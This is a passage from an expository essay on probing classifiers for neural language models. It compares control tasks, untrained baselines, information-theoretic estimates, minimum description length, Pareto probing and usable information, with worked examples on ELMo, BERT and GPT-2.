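Training the network seems to add only three points with all the data, but with 1% of the data it adds twenty, and the untrained network does worse than the lookup table. The same happened with supertags, a set of 1,327 finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. Cutting the data to 1% lowered the untrained network's score from 85.4 to 60.9, but the trained network's only from 93.0 to 83.9.

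Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data was recovering the neighbouring words from the untrained network's activations and memorising which tags went with which combinations. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word, choosing from about 1,000 candidates. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any trained one. This also suggests that the trained networks' lead in tagging didn't come from making nearby words easier to identify, because then they should have done better on this test too.

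Running the probe on an untrained network, with the real task unchanged, measures what training the network added. A control task instead replaces the real task and keeps the trained network's activations, to measure how much the probe can memorise from them. Hewitt and Liang present control tasks as a complement to untrained networks, and the ELMo results show why a researcher might want both.

### Is memorising a fault?

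Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need baselines, but they object to the control task. It gives even ambiguous words like "love" a single label, so a program with no learned parameters can solve it by looking up each word's label in the training data and guessing the most common label for new words. If 3% of the test words are new and the guess is right for 15% of those, the program scores 1 − 0.03 × 0.85, or about 97.5%.

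The lookup table is a weak objection by itself, because Hewitt and Liang wanted a task that rewards only memorising, and they describe nearly the same ceiling. It is stronger alongside another point from Pimentel and colleagues, that memorising is part of knowing a language, since people have to learn words one at a time. Pimentel and colleagues ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising. In Zhang and Bowman's data, a table of each word's most frequent tag was right 89.9% of the time, so most of part-of-speech tagging consists of knowing words.

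One reply is that selectivity penalises memorising by the probe, not by the network. If the network has learned that "dog" is a noun and groups it with the other nouns, the probe doesn't need to memorise anything about "dog". If the network instead gives each word an arbitrary code, only a probe that can memorise the codes can recover the tags. A selective probe would miss them, and it seems right to say that a layer with such codes doesn't make parts of speech explicit.

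Pimentel and colleagues also reject the question behind control tasks, whether a layer encodes a property or the probe has learned the task, as a false dichotomy. In their view, the purpose of a probe is to estimate mutual information, so a better probe gives a better estimate regardless of how it works. They allow that simple probes may show how easily a network's later layers could use the information, and they ask for a rigorous definition of this ease of use.

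The two sides interpret the same mistakes differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag was singular. They guessed that it was combining clues that the word was plural and that it was a name, which the linear probe was less able to do. They took this as a sign that less selective probes may give a less faithful picture of the network. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the larger probe made fewer mistakes overall, so the example favours the most accurate probe. The example is weak evidence for either view, because the two probes' accuracy differed by only 0.1 points.

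Their own baseline, the control function, removes information from the activations instead of randomising the labels. According to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), the two baselines lead to very similar estimation errors when both use cross-entropy, which also accounts for the probe's confidence.

### When two tests of selectivity disagree

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case in which control tasks and untrained networks gave opposite answers. Their method uses no separate probe. They gave the language model GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word to label, and had it predict the label as if it were the next word. To make GPT-2 perform this task, they trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens without changing the model's weights. They compared this method with two conventional probes, a logistic regression and a small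 neural network, both trained on GPT-2's activations.

| Method | Trained GPT-2, part of speech | Trained GPT-2, control | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, part of speech | Random GPT-2, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Small neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

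When Li and colleagues randomly reset GPT-2's weights, prompting scored 13.14% on parts of speech, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag, while the two ordinary probes scored 39% and 48%. By this test, prompting learns almost nothing by itself and is the most selective of the three methods. But on the control task with the trained GPT-2, prompting scored 74.48%, the highest of the three, which makes it the least selective by that measure.

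Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks, that random labels can't be encoded in the activations and so control accuracy must be due to the probe alone. If so, accuracy should be about the same whichever activations the probe reads. But when they ran the control task on the random GPT-2, all three methods did much worse, with prompting falling from 74.48% to 7.66%. Memorising a label for each word requires telling the words apart, and a trained network makes this easier for some methods. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the activations.

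A probe's selectivity depends on the representation being probed, so it is not a fixed property of the probe. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers already relied on this, since the same linear probe scored 71.2 on the control task with one layer and 65.2 with the other.

Li and colleagues' preferred test also has a weakness. A GPT-2 with random weights almost certainly keeps all the information in a sentence, so when prompting fails on that model, it shows only that prompting can't extract the information. They suggest that the prefix works by adjusting what the model's own layers do, which helps only if those layers have learned something. A method like this could still learn much of the task when applied to a trained model.

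### Choosing what the probe could memorise

Control tasks were designed for words, which recur in many sentences. In the survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) notes that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. A sentence usually occurs only once, so memorising its label doesn't help a probe on the test set. To design a control task for another kind of property, researchers have to decide what a probe could memorise that would still help it on new data.

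Some recent papers skip this step. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) cites Hewitt and Liang for a control that shuffles the labels and tests the probe on groups of examples left out of its training data. The probe's score fell to chance, and the paper concludes that its scores on the real labels reflect knowledge inside the model. But shuffled labels have no pattern that carries over to new groups, so even a probe that had memorised all its training data would score at chance. The control is a useful check that test data hasn't leaked into training, but it doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise.

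*Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses a control that gives each question one random answer from A to D. It finds a selectivity above 25% at one position in the model and below 10% at another. If the test questions are new to the probe, memorising the random answers doesn't help it on this control either, and selectivity is just accuracy on the real answers minus chance.

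The choice of control can greatly change the result. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a language model has memorised a text. Shuffled labels gave a baseline of about 0.5, which is chance. A second baseline, meant to measure how well a probe can distinguish texts for reasons unrelated to memorisation, was about 0.7 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in Mistral-7B. If shuffled labels had been the only control, the whole difference between the two baselines would have looked like evidence of memorisation.

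Another option is to make memorising useless. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read from a model's activations how many times a letter occurs in a word. No word appeared in both the training and the test set, so they saw no need for a control task. This split rules out memorising whole words, but it may not rule out memorising parts of them, because the probe read the activations at a word's last token and different words can end in the same token. A probe that had learned how many times "s" occurs in "ness" could use that to help predict the count for many new words. Datta and colleagues also ran a version in which the training and test words had no tokens in common, which prevents this.

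Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) chose their controls more carefully in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from 25 reasoning tasks step by step. They then copied the activations at each step into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. They trained a linear probe to predict this label and tested it on new questions. Its average AUROC was 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random recovering example above a random failed one, so 0.5 is chance.

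A probe could do well here without reading anything about the solution. Activations from early in the reasoning are recovering more often than later ones, so it might just work out how far along the model is. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a control for each form of this shortcut:

- The origin control gives every position in the reasoning one random label, which holds for all questions. This is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words. The probe can solve it only by recognising positions.
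- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but which questions succeed there becomes random. The probe can solve it only by learning those rates.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
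| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The probes could recognise positions to some extent, but using success rates by position raised their scores only slightly above chance. Position therefore explains little of the real score. Some cases are weaker than the averages suggest. On Causal Judgement, a task about cause and blame, the probe for Qwen scored 0.524, with selectivities of −0.021 and 0.042, so there was almost no success to explain.

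Neither control accounts for question difficulty. Shuffling labels within a position mixes easy questions with hard ones, so a probe that detects easy questions would outperform both controls. This might explain some of the 0.284 and 0.263.

### What high selectivity licenses

Control tasks are now standard advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists them first among its standards for probing. According to the survey, high selectivity is a sign that the probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

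A probe can have high selectivity even when it has learned the task, because memorising is only one way to learn. Suppose a layer stores only the spelling of each word, in a form that a linear probe can read. The probe could learn that words ending in "-ly" are usually adverbs and that capitalised words are usually names. It would do fairly well on parts of speech, because these rules also work on new words. The rules wouldn't help with the random labels of the control task, so the probe would do badly there if it had little room to memorise. Its selectivity would then be high, even though the layer contains only spelling and the probe learned the link to grammar from its training labels. This could happen to some extent with ELMo, which builds its word vectors from letters.

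High selectivity does support a narrower claim, that a probe of this kind, trained on this much data from this layer, can't memorise arbitrary labels nearly as well as it predicts the real ones. The real labels must therefore follow some pattern in the activations that the probe can pick up, either the property itself or something correlated with it. But the size of the gap doesn't measure how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the layer, because the probe may have memorised much less on the real task than it could have. If a probe reaches 97% accuracy with a selectivity of 26, for example, memorising may account for far fewer than the other 71 points.

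We can conclude even less from low selectivity. The probe could have reached its accuracy by memorising, but the layer may still hold the property in a simple form. On ELMo's first layer, the probe with one hidden layer had a selectivity of only 4.5, while a linear probe on the same activations reached nearly the same accuracy with a selectivity of 26.

Barez and colleagues also consider probing appropriate for comparing how strongly different layers encode a property. Such comparisons need care, because in ELMo one layer has higher probe accuracy and the other has higher selectivity. Barez and colleagues consider probing inappropriate for supporting claims that a model uses a property, and selectivity doesn't change that, because it is calculated from two probe accuracies.

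## Should one always use the most powerful probe?

Control tasks favour probes that are bad at memorising, which usually means small ones. Pimentel and colleagues, who see probing as a way to estimate mutual information, instead recommend the most accurate probe researchers can train, however large.

### Why a better probe gives a better estimate

Let T be a word's part of speech and R the network's activations at that word. Their mutual information is H(T) − H(T | R). A researcher can estimate the first term by counting tags. The second depends on the true probabilities p(t | r), which nobody knows. A probe gives its own probabilities q(t | r) instead, and its cross-entropy, H_q(T | R), is the average of −log₂ q(t | r) over words and their correct tags. This splits into two parts:

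H_q(T | R) = E[−log₂ p(t | r)] + E[log₂ (p(t | r) / q(t | r))] = H(T | R) + KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. Therefore

I(T; R) = H(T) − H_q(T | R) + KL ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

The right-hand side is a lower bound that a researcher can calculate, and it is below the true value by exactly the KL term. A better probe has a smaller KL term, so its bound is closer to the true value.

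For example, suppose that a word with certain activations is a noun with probability 3/4 and a verb with probability 1/4. The entropy of the tag is then 0.81 bits. A probe that gives each tag a probability of 1/2 has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, 0.19 bits more than the entropy. A probe that gives "noun" a probability of 0.99 has a cross-entropy of 1.67 bits. The lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.81 bits, which a probe achieves only by giving the true probabilities.

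This is why "the probe learned the task" is no objection to an estimate of mutual information. A large probe can memorise its training data, but its expected cross-entropy on new data can't fall below H(T | R). If the activations contained no information about the tags, no probe could beat one that ignored the activations and assigned each tag a probability equal to its overall frequency. A weak probe can easily miss information that is there, as the linear regression did with the two coins.

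Probing can show that information is present but not that it is missing, because even the best available probe may have a large KL. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information can't be much larger than the logarithm of the number of samples, unless it relies on assumptions about the data. With 25,000 samples, the limit is about 36 bits. This is ten times the entropy of English parts of speech, so the limit matters only for properties with far more possible values, such as the full text of a paragraph.

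### How much does context add?

A probe can tag most words correctly just by identifying them. To measure what BERT's activations add, Pimentel and colleagues use a control function, c, that replaces the activations at a word with a fixed vector for that word, so "love" gets the same vector in every sentence. The gain is the information that this step loses:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

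By the data-processing inequality, the gain can't be negative. It equals the conditional mutual information I(T; R | c(R)), which is the information about the tag that the activations add to the word's fixed vector.

To estimate the gain, Pimentel and colleagues trained one probe on the activations of a multilingual version of BERT and another on fixed word vectors, then subtracted the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's. The word vectors came from fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from pieces of its spelling. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks of various sizes and kept the one that did best on validation data.

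In English, the entropy of the part-of-speech tags was 3.61 bits. The probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so BERT's activations contain at least 3.38 bits about the tags, or 94% of the total. The probe on fastText left 0.39 bits. The estimated gain of BERT over fastText is therefore 0.39 − 0.23 = 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy.

They repeated this in ten other languages and with a second task, predicting dependency labels, which name the relation between a word and the word it depends on. "Love" is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love", so this task should depend more on context. The table gives entropies in bits for parts of speech. It gives gains as a percentage of each task's entropy, calculated from unrounded figures.

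| Language | Training words | Entropy of tags | Left given BERT | Left given fastText | Gain, parts of speech | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −2.0% | 3.1% |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 4.4% | 12.2% |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −2.0% | 2.2% |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.8% | 8.6% |
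| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −3.5% | 1.6% |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.1% | 6.2% |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −4.2% | 1.2% |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 2.8% | 8.0% |

The gain for parts of speech was positive in only five of the eleven languages. The gain for dependency labels was positive in all eleven, but never much above 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech, which makes tagging a poor test of what a network does with context.

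The percentages understate BERT's contribution. The English fastText probe left only 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the tags, so no network could have shown a gain above 11%. BERT removed about 40% of that uncertainty, and 55% of the uncertainty that fastText left about English dependency labels.

### Why some gains are negative

Each of the two cross-entropies is too high by its own probe's KL, so

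estimated gain = true gain + KL(word vectors) − KL(activations)

In Turkish, the estimated gain for parts of speech was −0.13 bits. Since the true gain is at least zero, the probe on BERT's activations must have had a KL divergence at least 0.13 bits larger than the other probe's. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the finite training data. BERT's activations for a word also vary from sentence to sentence, so the probe has more to learn than one that always receives the same vector for that word.

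The error can also inflate the gain. If a set of vectors gives every word a different vector, each vector identifies its word. All such sets therefore contain the same information about a word's tag, and the true gain over each of them should be the same. In English, however, the estimated gain was 0.16 bits over fastText, 0.41 over vectors that the probe learned from scratch, and 0.48 over fixed random vectors. These differences come entirely from the probes. If a word never occurred in the training data, a probe can't infer its tag from a random vector, but fastText can give the word a vector similar to those of words with similar spellings.

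The argument for powerful probes is therefore weaker for the gain than for a single estimate. A cross-entropy is an upper bound on an entropy, but McAllester and Stratos point out that a difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Improving the probe on the activations raises the estimated gain, and improving the probe on the word vectors lowers it. Both probes have to be good, and nobody can calculate how far either is from perfect.

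### What a perfect probe would measure

If both probes were perfect, the KL terms would disappear and the gain would be

I(T; S) − I(T; W) = I(T; S | W)

where S is the sentence and W is the word. This is how much the sentence reveals about a word's tag once we know the word. BERT appears nowhere in the formula. The answer would be the same for any other network whose activations identify the sentence, including nearly any transformer with random weights. For such networks, better probes make the estimates more alike, and any difference between networks comes from the probes' errors.

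Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that future work should study ease of extraction instead. They also warn that counting a probe's layers is not enough to measure ease, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough.

A year later, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) wrote in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* that the earlier analysis covered only the limit of unlimited data, in which "the probing enterprise is not fully sensible". With unlimited data and computation, one could learn any task directly from sentences and would have no reason to use BERT. They instead asked how much information a learner can get from the activations after seeing a given number of labelled examples.

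On this view, a negative result can be a real finding. When trained on very few examples of dependency labels, probes on BERT and similar models overfitted and did worse than a predictor that used only the frequencies of the labels. In English part-of-speech tagging, random word vectors began far behind fastText and slowly caught up as the training data grew, as one would expect if the two contain the same information but the random vectors are harder to use.

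Hewitt and colleagues conclude instead, from their example of the encrypted document, that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. They treat the choice of probe as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. A linear probe, for example, tests whether a weighted sum of the network's activations can recover the property. The researcher should first choose a family of probes, which determines the operations allowed, for reasons that don't depend on the scores, and then look for the best probe within that family.

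This seems right if the question is whether a network represents something explicitly. If the question is only whether the information is present, Pimentel and colleagues' original advice is better. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether someone could recover patients' names from a network's stored activations. An attacker has no reason to use only linear probes, so the hospital shouldn't either. If a powerful probe recovers the names, an attacker could too, however much the probe had to learn. If it fails, a better probe might still succeed.

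### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

Zining Zhu and Frank Rudzicz, in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, used Pimentel and colleagues' own formula to defend Hewitt and Liang's question about whether the probe has learned the task. They rearranged it as

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

and argued that a low cross-entropy can come from either high mutual information or a small KL. In the second case, they say, the probe has learned the task.

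The formula doesn't support this "either". H(T) − I(T; R) equals H(T | R), and neither this nor the KL can be negative, so a low cross-entropy requires both to be low. For example, the English cross-entropy of 0.23 bits implies that the KL was at most 0.23 bits and the mutual information at least 3.38. The formula also shows that when two probes read the same activations, any difference in their cross-entropy comes from the probes. But neither term measures how much work a probe does, so a probe that breaks a cipher and a probe that reads plain text could have the same mutual information and KL.

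Zhu and Rudzicz also showed that, when both kinds of control use cross-entropy, the error of each is a difference between two KL terms. Under perfect randomisation, the control labels are independent of the activations, and the control vectors are independent of the tags. The two errors then differ only by terms that don't depend on the network. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, describe these independence assumptions as idealised.

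The original designs don't meet the conditions for the equivalence, so it doesn't cover the controls that the two sides disagreed about. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, the labels depend on the words, which the activations identify, and fastText vectors contain most of the information about a word's tag.

The experiments also only weakly support the equivalence of selectivity and gain. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by each criterion. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same control, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. But these numbers are all close to zero, so a probe's rank on one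 criterion is a poor predictor of its rank on another. Belinkov nevertheless describes the two criteria as almost equivalent in theory and in practice. The two criteria did lead to some of the same rules of thumb, including that smaller probes are usually better and that a little weight decay helps.

### Current practice

Many researchers still choose linear probes, even when larger ones score higher. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), a study of how models encode directions and angles, reports that non-linear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions. With both kinds of probe, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better than LLaMA2-7B, and its accuracy rose until layer 20 and then fell. Belinkov mentions several earlier studies in which simple and complex probes ranked networks in the same order, but they don't always, as the ELMo results on selectivity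 show.

Mao and colleagues take another approach to the worry about what the probe learns. They use a powerful learner but withhold the correct answers. The learner is the language model itself, which they train with rewards assigned at random. In one experiment, the training prompts asked the model to solve a mathematical problem but contained random tokens where the problem should have been. The model's accuracy on real arithmetic problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. The rewards can't have taught it which answers were correct. Picking the best run does use the correct answers, but a choice among 32 runs can convey at most 5 bits. However, the method measures what further training can get out of a model, not what a particular layer contains.

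A probe can also be more powerful than a linear one without being unlimited. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues that a non-linear probe family should be chosen on principle, since a probe that can approximate any function may succeed through its own power. It proposes that the family should contain the same functions after any affine change to the activations, such as a rotation, stretch or shift. Polynomials of degree two or less meet this condition, because an affine change to their inputs gives another polynomial of degree two or less. A probe from this family would read the second coin without error, since b = (z₁ − z₂)².

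## How can ease of extraction be measured?

With unlimited data and computing power, all the information in a network's activations is equally easy to extract. Any measure of ease therefore has to restrict how the information is extracted. The main proposals limit the number of labelled examples, the complexity of the probe, or the kind of function it can compute. Each requires the researcher to make a choice that can change the result.

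### Sending the labels in as few bits as possible

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats probing as a communication problem. Alice has some activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, Alice could send each label in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label, so she would need almost no bits for labels the probe predicts confidently and correctly. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the description length of the labels has to include the bits needed to get it to him.

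Online coding does this without sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, random starting weights and training procedure. They also divide the n examples into blocks that end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n.

1. Alice sends the first block with a code that treats all K possible labels as equally likely, which costs log₂ K bits per label.
2. Both train a probe on the first block. They get the same probe, because they start from the same weights and use the same data.
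3. Alice uses this probe to encode the second block. Both then train a new probe on the first two blocks, she uses it to encode the third, and so on.

The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels of block i + 1 | activations of block i + 1)

where θᵢ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first i blocks, and i runs from 1 to S − 1. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the amount sent.

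The table shows an invented example with 16 words, four possible tags and two layers. It gives the probability that the current probe assigns to each correct tag, and the resulting code length of the block.

| Words | Layer A, probability | Layer A, bits | Layer B, probability | Layer B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 3–4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 5–8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
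| 9–16 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Total | | 7.8 | | 13.2 |

The two probes are equally accurate by the last block, so final accuracy wouldn't distinguish the layers. Layer B still needs 5.4 more bits because its probe took more examples to learn the tags.

Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo on the part-of-speech task and Hewitt and Liang's control task, using a large probe with low selectivity. The code lengths are in thousands of bits.

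| Activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Code, real tags | Code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| ELMo, second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits to send. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe settings. The probe was more accurate on the random tags in eight settings, but the random tags had the longer code in all ten.

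"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" also tests a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights directly. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send, and training removes hidden units that take more bits to send than they save in encoding the labels. On ELMo's first layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

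Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights above them. On a second part-of-speech dataset, first-layer accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, while the online codes were 192,000 and 294,000 bits long. However, when the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for the second layer was slightly longer for the trained network than for the random one, although the online code was shorter.

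### How much data should the reader have?

A description length depends on the size of the dataset. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that changing the size can reverse the ranking of two representations. In one example, each input is a random string of bits, and its label records whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd. The probe isn't given these positions. One representation is the raw string, and the other is the correct label with random errors.

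With strings of 20 bits and an error rate of 10%, each label takes about 0.47 bits to encode given the noisy label, however much data the probe has been trained on. Given the raw strings, a probe that solves the equations exactly needs 1 bit for each string that adds information about the positions. After 20 such strings, the positions are fully determined and further labels take no bits. The noisy label therefore gives a shorter total code than the raw strings for 30 labels (about 14 bits versus 20), but a longer one for 100 labels (about 47 versus 20).

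Whitney and colleagues therefore fix a target loss instead of a dataset. The researcher chooses a tolerance ε, the highest average loss that counts as solving the task. One measure is the number of examples a probe needs to get its loss below ε. Another, surplus description length, adds up the probe's loss above ε as the number of examples grows. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, a probe on the raw string needs a little over 20 examples, and a probe on the noisy label never succeeds. With a tolerance of 0.5 bits, however, the probe on the noisy label succeeds almost at once. Which representation scores better still depends on the researcher's choice, but at least that choice is about how good a solution has to be.

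Pimentel and Cotterell, who limit the number of labelled examples, treat the probe as an agent that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on a set of examples, d. The Bayesian mutual information between the activations R and the tags T is

I_θ(R → T | d) = H_θ(T | d) − H_θ(T | R, d)

The first term is the agent's cross-entropy for new words without the activations, and the second is its cross-entropy with them. Pimentel and Cotterell choose priors that make the difference zero when there is no data. With unlimited data, the difference approaches the true mutual information if the agent's family of predictors includes the true probabilities. Otherwise, it approaches the most information that this family can extract.

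Bayesian mutual information can be negative when a learner has little data, because the data can mislead it. Suppose an agent believes that two independent fair coins tend to match, and gives a match a probability of 2/3. Before seeing the first coin, it gives heads and tails on the second equal probabilities, so its log loss is 1 bit. After seeing the first coin, its average log loss is 1.085 bits, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. Enough tosses would correct the belief and bring the value back to zero.

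Pimentel and Cotterell varied the amount of data from a single example to a whole corpus. Among the models they tested in English, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, made parts of speech and dependency labels easiest to extract. Their measure in principle limits only the amount of data, but in practice it also depends on the priors and on the probes, which had at most two hidden layers.

### Accuracy at every level of complexity

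A researcher can also limit the probe instead of the data. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue that settling on one limit is a mistake. They point out that insisting on the simplest probes gives absurd results. A one-hot vector represents a word as a list of zeros with a single 1 in a position unique to that word. A very simple probe can do little more than identify the word, and nothing identifies a word more plainly than a one-hot vector. The simplest probes therefore favoured one-hot vectors over BERT in all five languages tested.

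Pimentel and colleagues train many probes on each set of activations and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a curve, and the area under it, the Pareto hypervolume, summarises how accurate probes are across the range of complexities.

The researcher still has to define complexity. For linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues used the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the probe uses, and the nuclear norm, a smoother measure that also depends on the size of the weights. For non-linear probes, they shuffled the labels of the training examples and measured how many of the shuffled labels a probe of the same design could memorise. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, this method can give different occurrences of a word different labels, and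 it tests the probe on the training data.

When probe complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors both beat BERT at every level of complexity on part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the task being too easy, since giving each word its usual tag was right for 86% of English words. They then had probes reconstruct a sentence's full dependency tree, using shuffled labels to measure complexity. The hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where it scored 0.25 against 0.27.

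Pimentel and Cotterell later disputed the need for harder tasks. Even parts of speech are hard for a probe to learn from only a few labelled examples, and the differences between representations then reappear. *Pareto Probing* criticises description length because a code for a probe's weights depends on a prior over those weights, and a researcher can choose a prior that favours almost any probe.

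### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limit into the definition of information. The researcher chooses a family V of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest cross-entropy that any member can reach:

H_V(Y | Z) = inf E[−log₂ f(y | z)], over all f in V

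H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that see no input. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

The definition requires that a predictor can always ignore its input, so seeing Z never makes prediction worse and usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains linear regressions with a fixed error variance, it is proportional to the variance that the best regression explains.

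The two coins show how much the family matters. The layer holds z₁ = a and z₂ = a XOR b, and the property is b. Without the activations, the best any predictor can do is give b = 1 a probability of 1/2, so H_V(b) = 1 bit. A logistic regression predicts

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + c))

With all weights and c at zero, q = 1/2 and the loss is 1 bit. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is proportional to the average of (q − b)zᵢ, which is zero because b is uncorrelated with both activations. The slope with respect to c is also zero, because b is 1 half the time. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so this point is a minimum. Therefore H_V(b | Z) = 1 bit, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. With unrestricted predictors, the usable information is 1 bit.

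The answer is zero even though a linear threshold classifies three of the four cases correctly, because the measure penalizes confident mistakes and accuracy does not. A logistic regression with that threshold's weights computes the sum z₁ + z₂ − 0.5. Its loss is 0.68 bits on each case it gets right and 2.45 bits on the one it gets wrong, an average of 1.13 bits, which is worse than guessing.

If the next layer computes (a, b), a logistic regression can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by increasing its weight on b. The usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't hold for usable information. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage, because steps such as decryption make information easier to use.

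Usable information also depends on the direction of the prediction. Multiplying two large primes is easy and factoring their product is hard, so for predictors with limited computing time, the primes contain more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the measure as an "observer-relative" version of Shannon's information. It also defines usable information for a single example, which can be negative when the predictor would have done better without the input.

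Restricting the family also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that for sufficiently simple families, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples.

### What a layer adds to a baseline

Subtracting a word-vector probe's score from a layer probe's score can mislead, because the layer and the vectors may hold different information. Suppose a layer records whether "love" is a noun or a verb but nothing about unambiguous words such as "dogs". A probe on this layer would score lower than one on word vectors, making the difference negative, even though the layer holds exactly the information the word vectors lack.

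Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by conditional probing. They train one probe on the baseline B together with the activations Z, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. The difference between their cross-entropies estimates

I_V(Z → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, Z)

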